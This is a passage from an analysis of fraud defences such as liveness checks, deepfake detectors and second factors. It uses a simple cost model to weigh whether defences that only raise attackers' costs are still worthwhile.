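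### Whether raising the cost is enough

Defenders can reply that no defence is perfect, but that one is still worth having if it makes attacks slower or more expensive. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues make this argument for their virtual camera detector.

The argument is stronger than it may look. Suppose that an open account yields G dollars on average, each attempt costs c dollars, and a fraction p of attempts succeed. An attacker who wants money earns

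pG − c

per attempt. If G is $1,000 and c is $20, the attacker earns $80 per attempt when 10% succeed, $10 when 3% succeed, and loses $10 when 1% succeed. A defence that still lets through one fake in a hundred would make this fraud pointless, although a security tester would call the same defence broken.

Lower pass rates also make attacks easier to detect. At a 10% pass rate, an attacker needs about ten attempts for each success, and at 1% about a hundred. Each failure gives the service another chance to notice the attack. This is the best argument for using weak detectors, but it holds only if someone monitors the failures.

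The reply fails when the attacker stands to gain a lot. If the account holds $100,000, the attacker nets an average of $980 per attempt even if only 1% of attempts succeed. Google's 2019 figures fit this, since login checks did worst against attacks aimed at a particular person.

It also matters whether the attacker pays a cost once or for every victim, and the cost of breaking a detector is mostly paid once. If a working fake costs $50,000 to develop, the attacker in the example recovers that after 625 attempts at a 10% pass rate, and anyone who buys the tool afterwards pays less. Li and colleagues needed one server with four graphics cards, and five of their six deepfake methods already had open-source code.

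A second factor can force attackers to do extra work for every victim, because each customer has a different phone or key. The amount of work depends on the factor. A rented phishing kit can collect texted codes from many people with little extra work, but there is no comparably easy way to steal a thousand people's security keys. Malicious apps like those in Thailand fall in between, since each victim has to install one.

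Delaying an attacker helps only if the defender uses the time to update the system or warn the customer. If a criminal needs five weeks to get past a liveness check, the vendor can change the check in the meantime, as Incode did between rounds of testing. Similarly, a waiting period for newly registered phones gives a customer who has been warned time to object.

Making one route harder can also push attackers to another. If a bank buys the best liveness check in the DHS Rally, fake faces become much harder to use, but a criminal can still try to open an account in someone else's name with a forged identity card.
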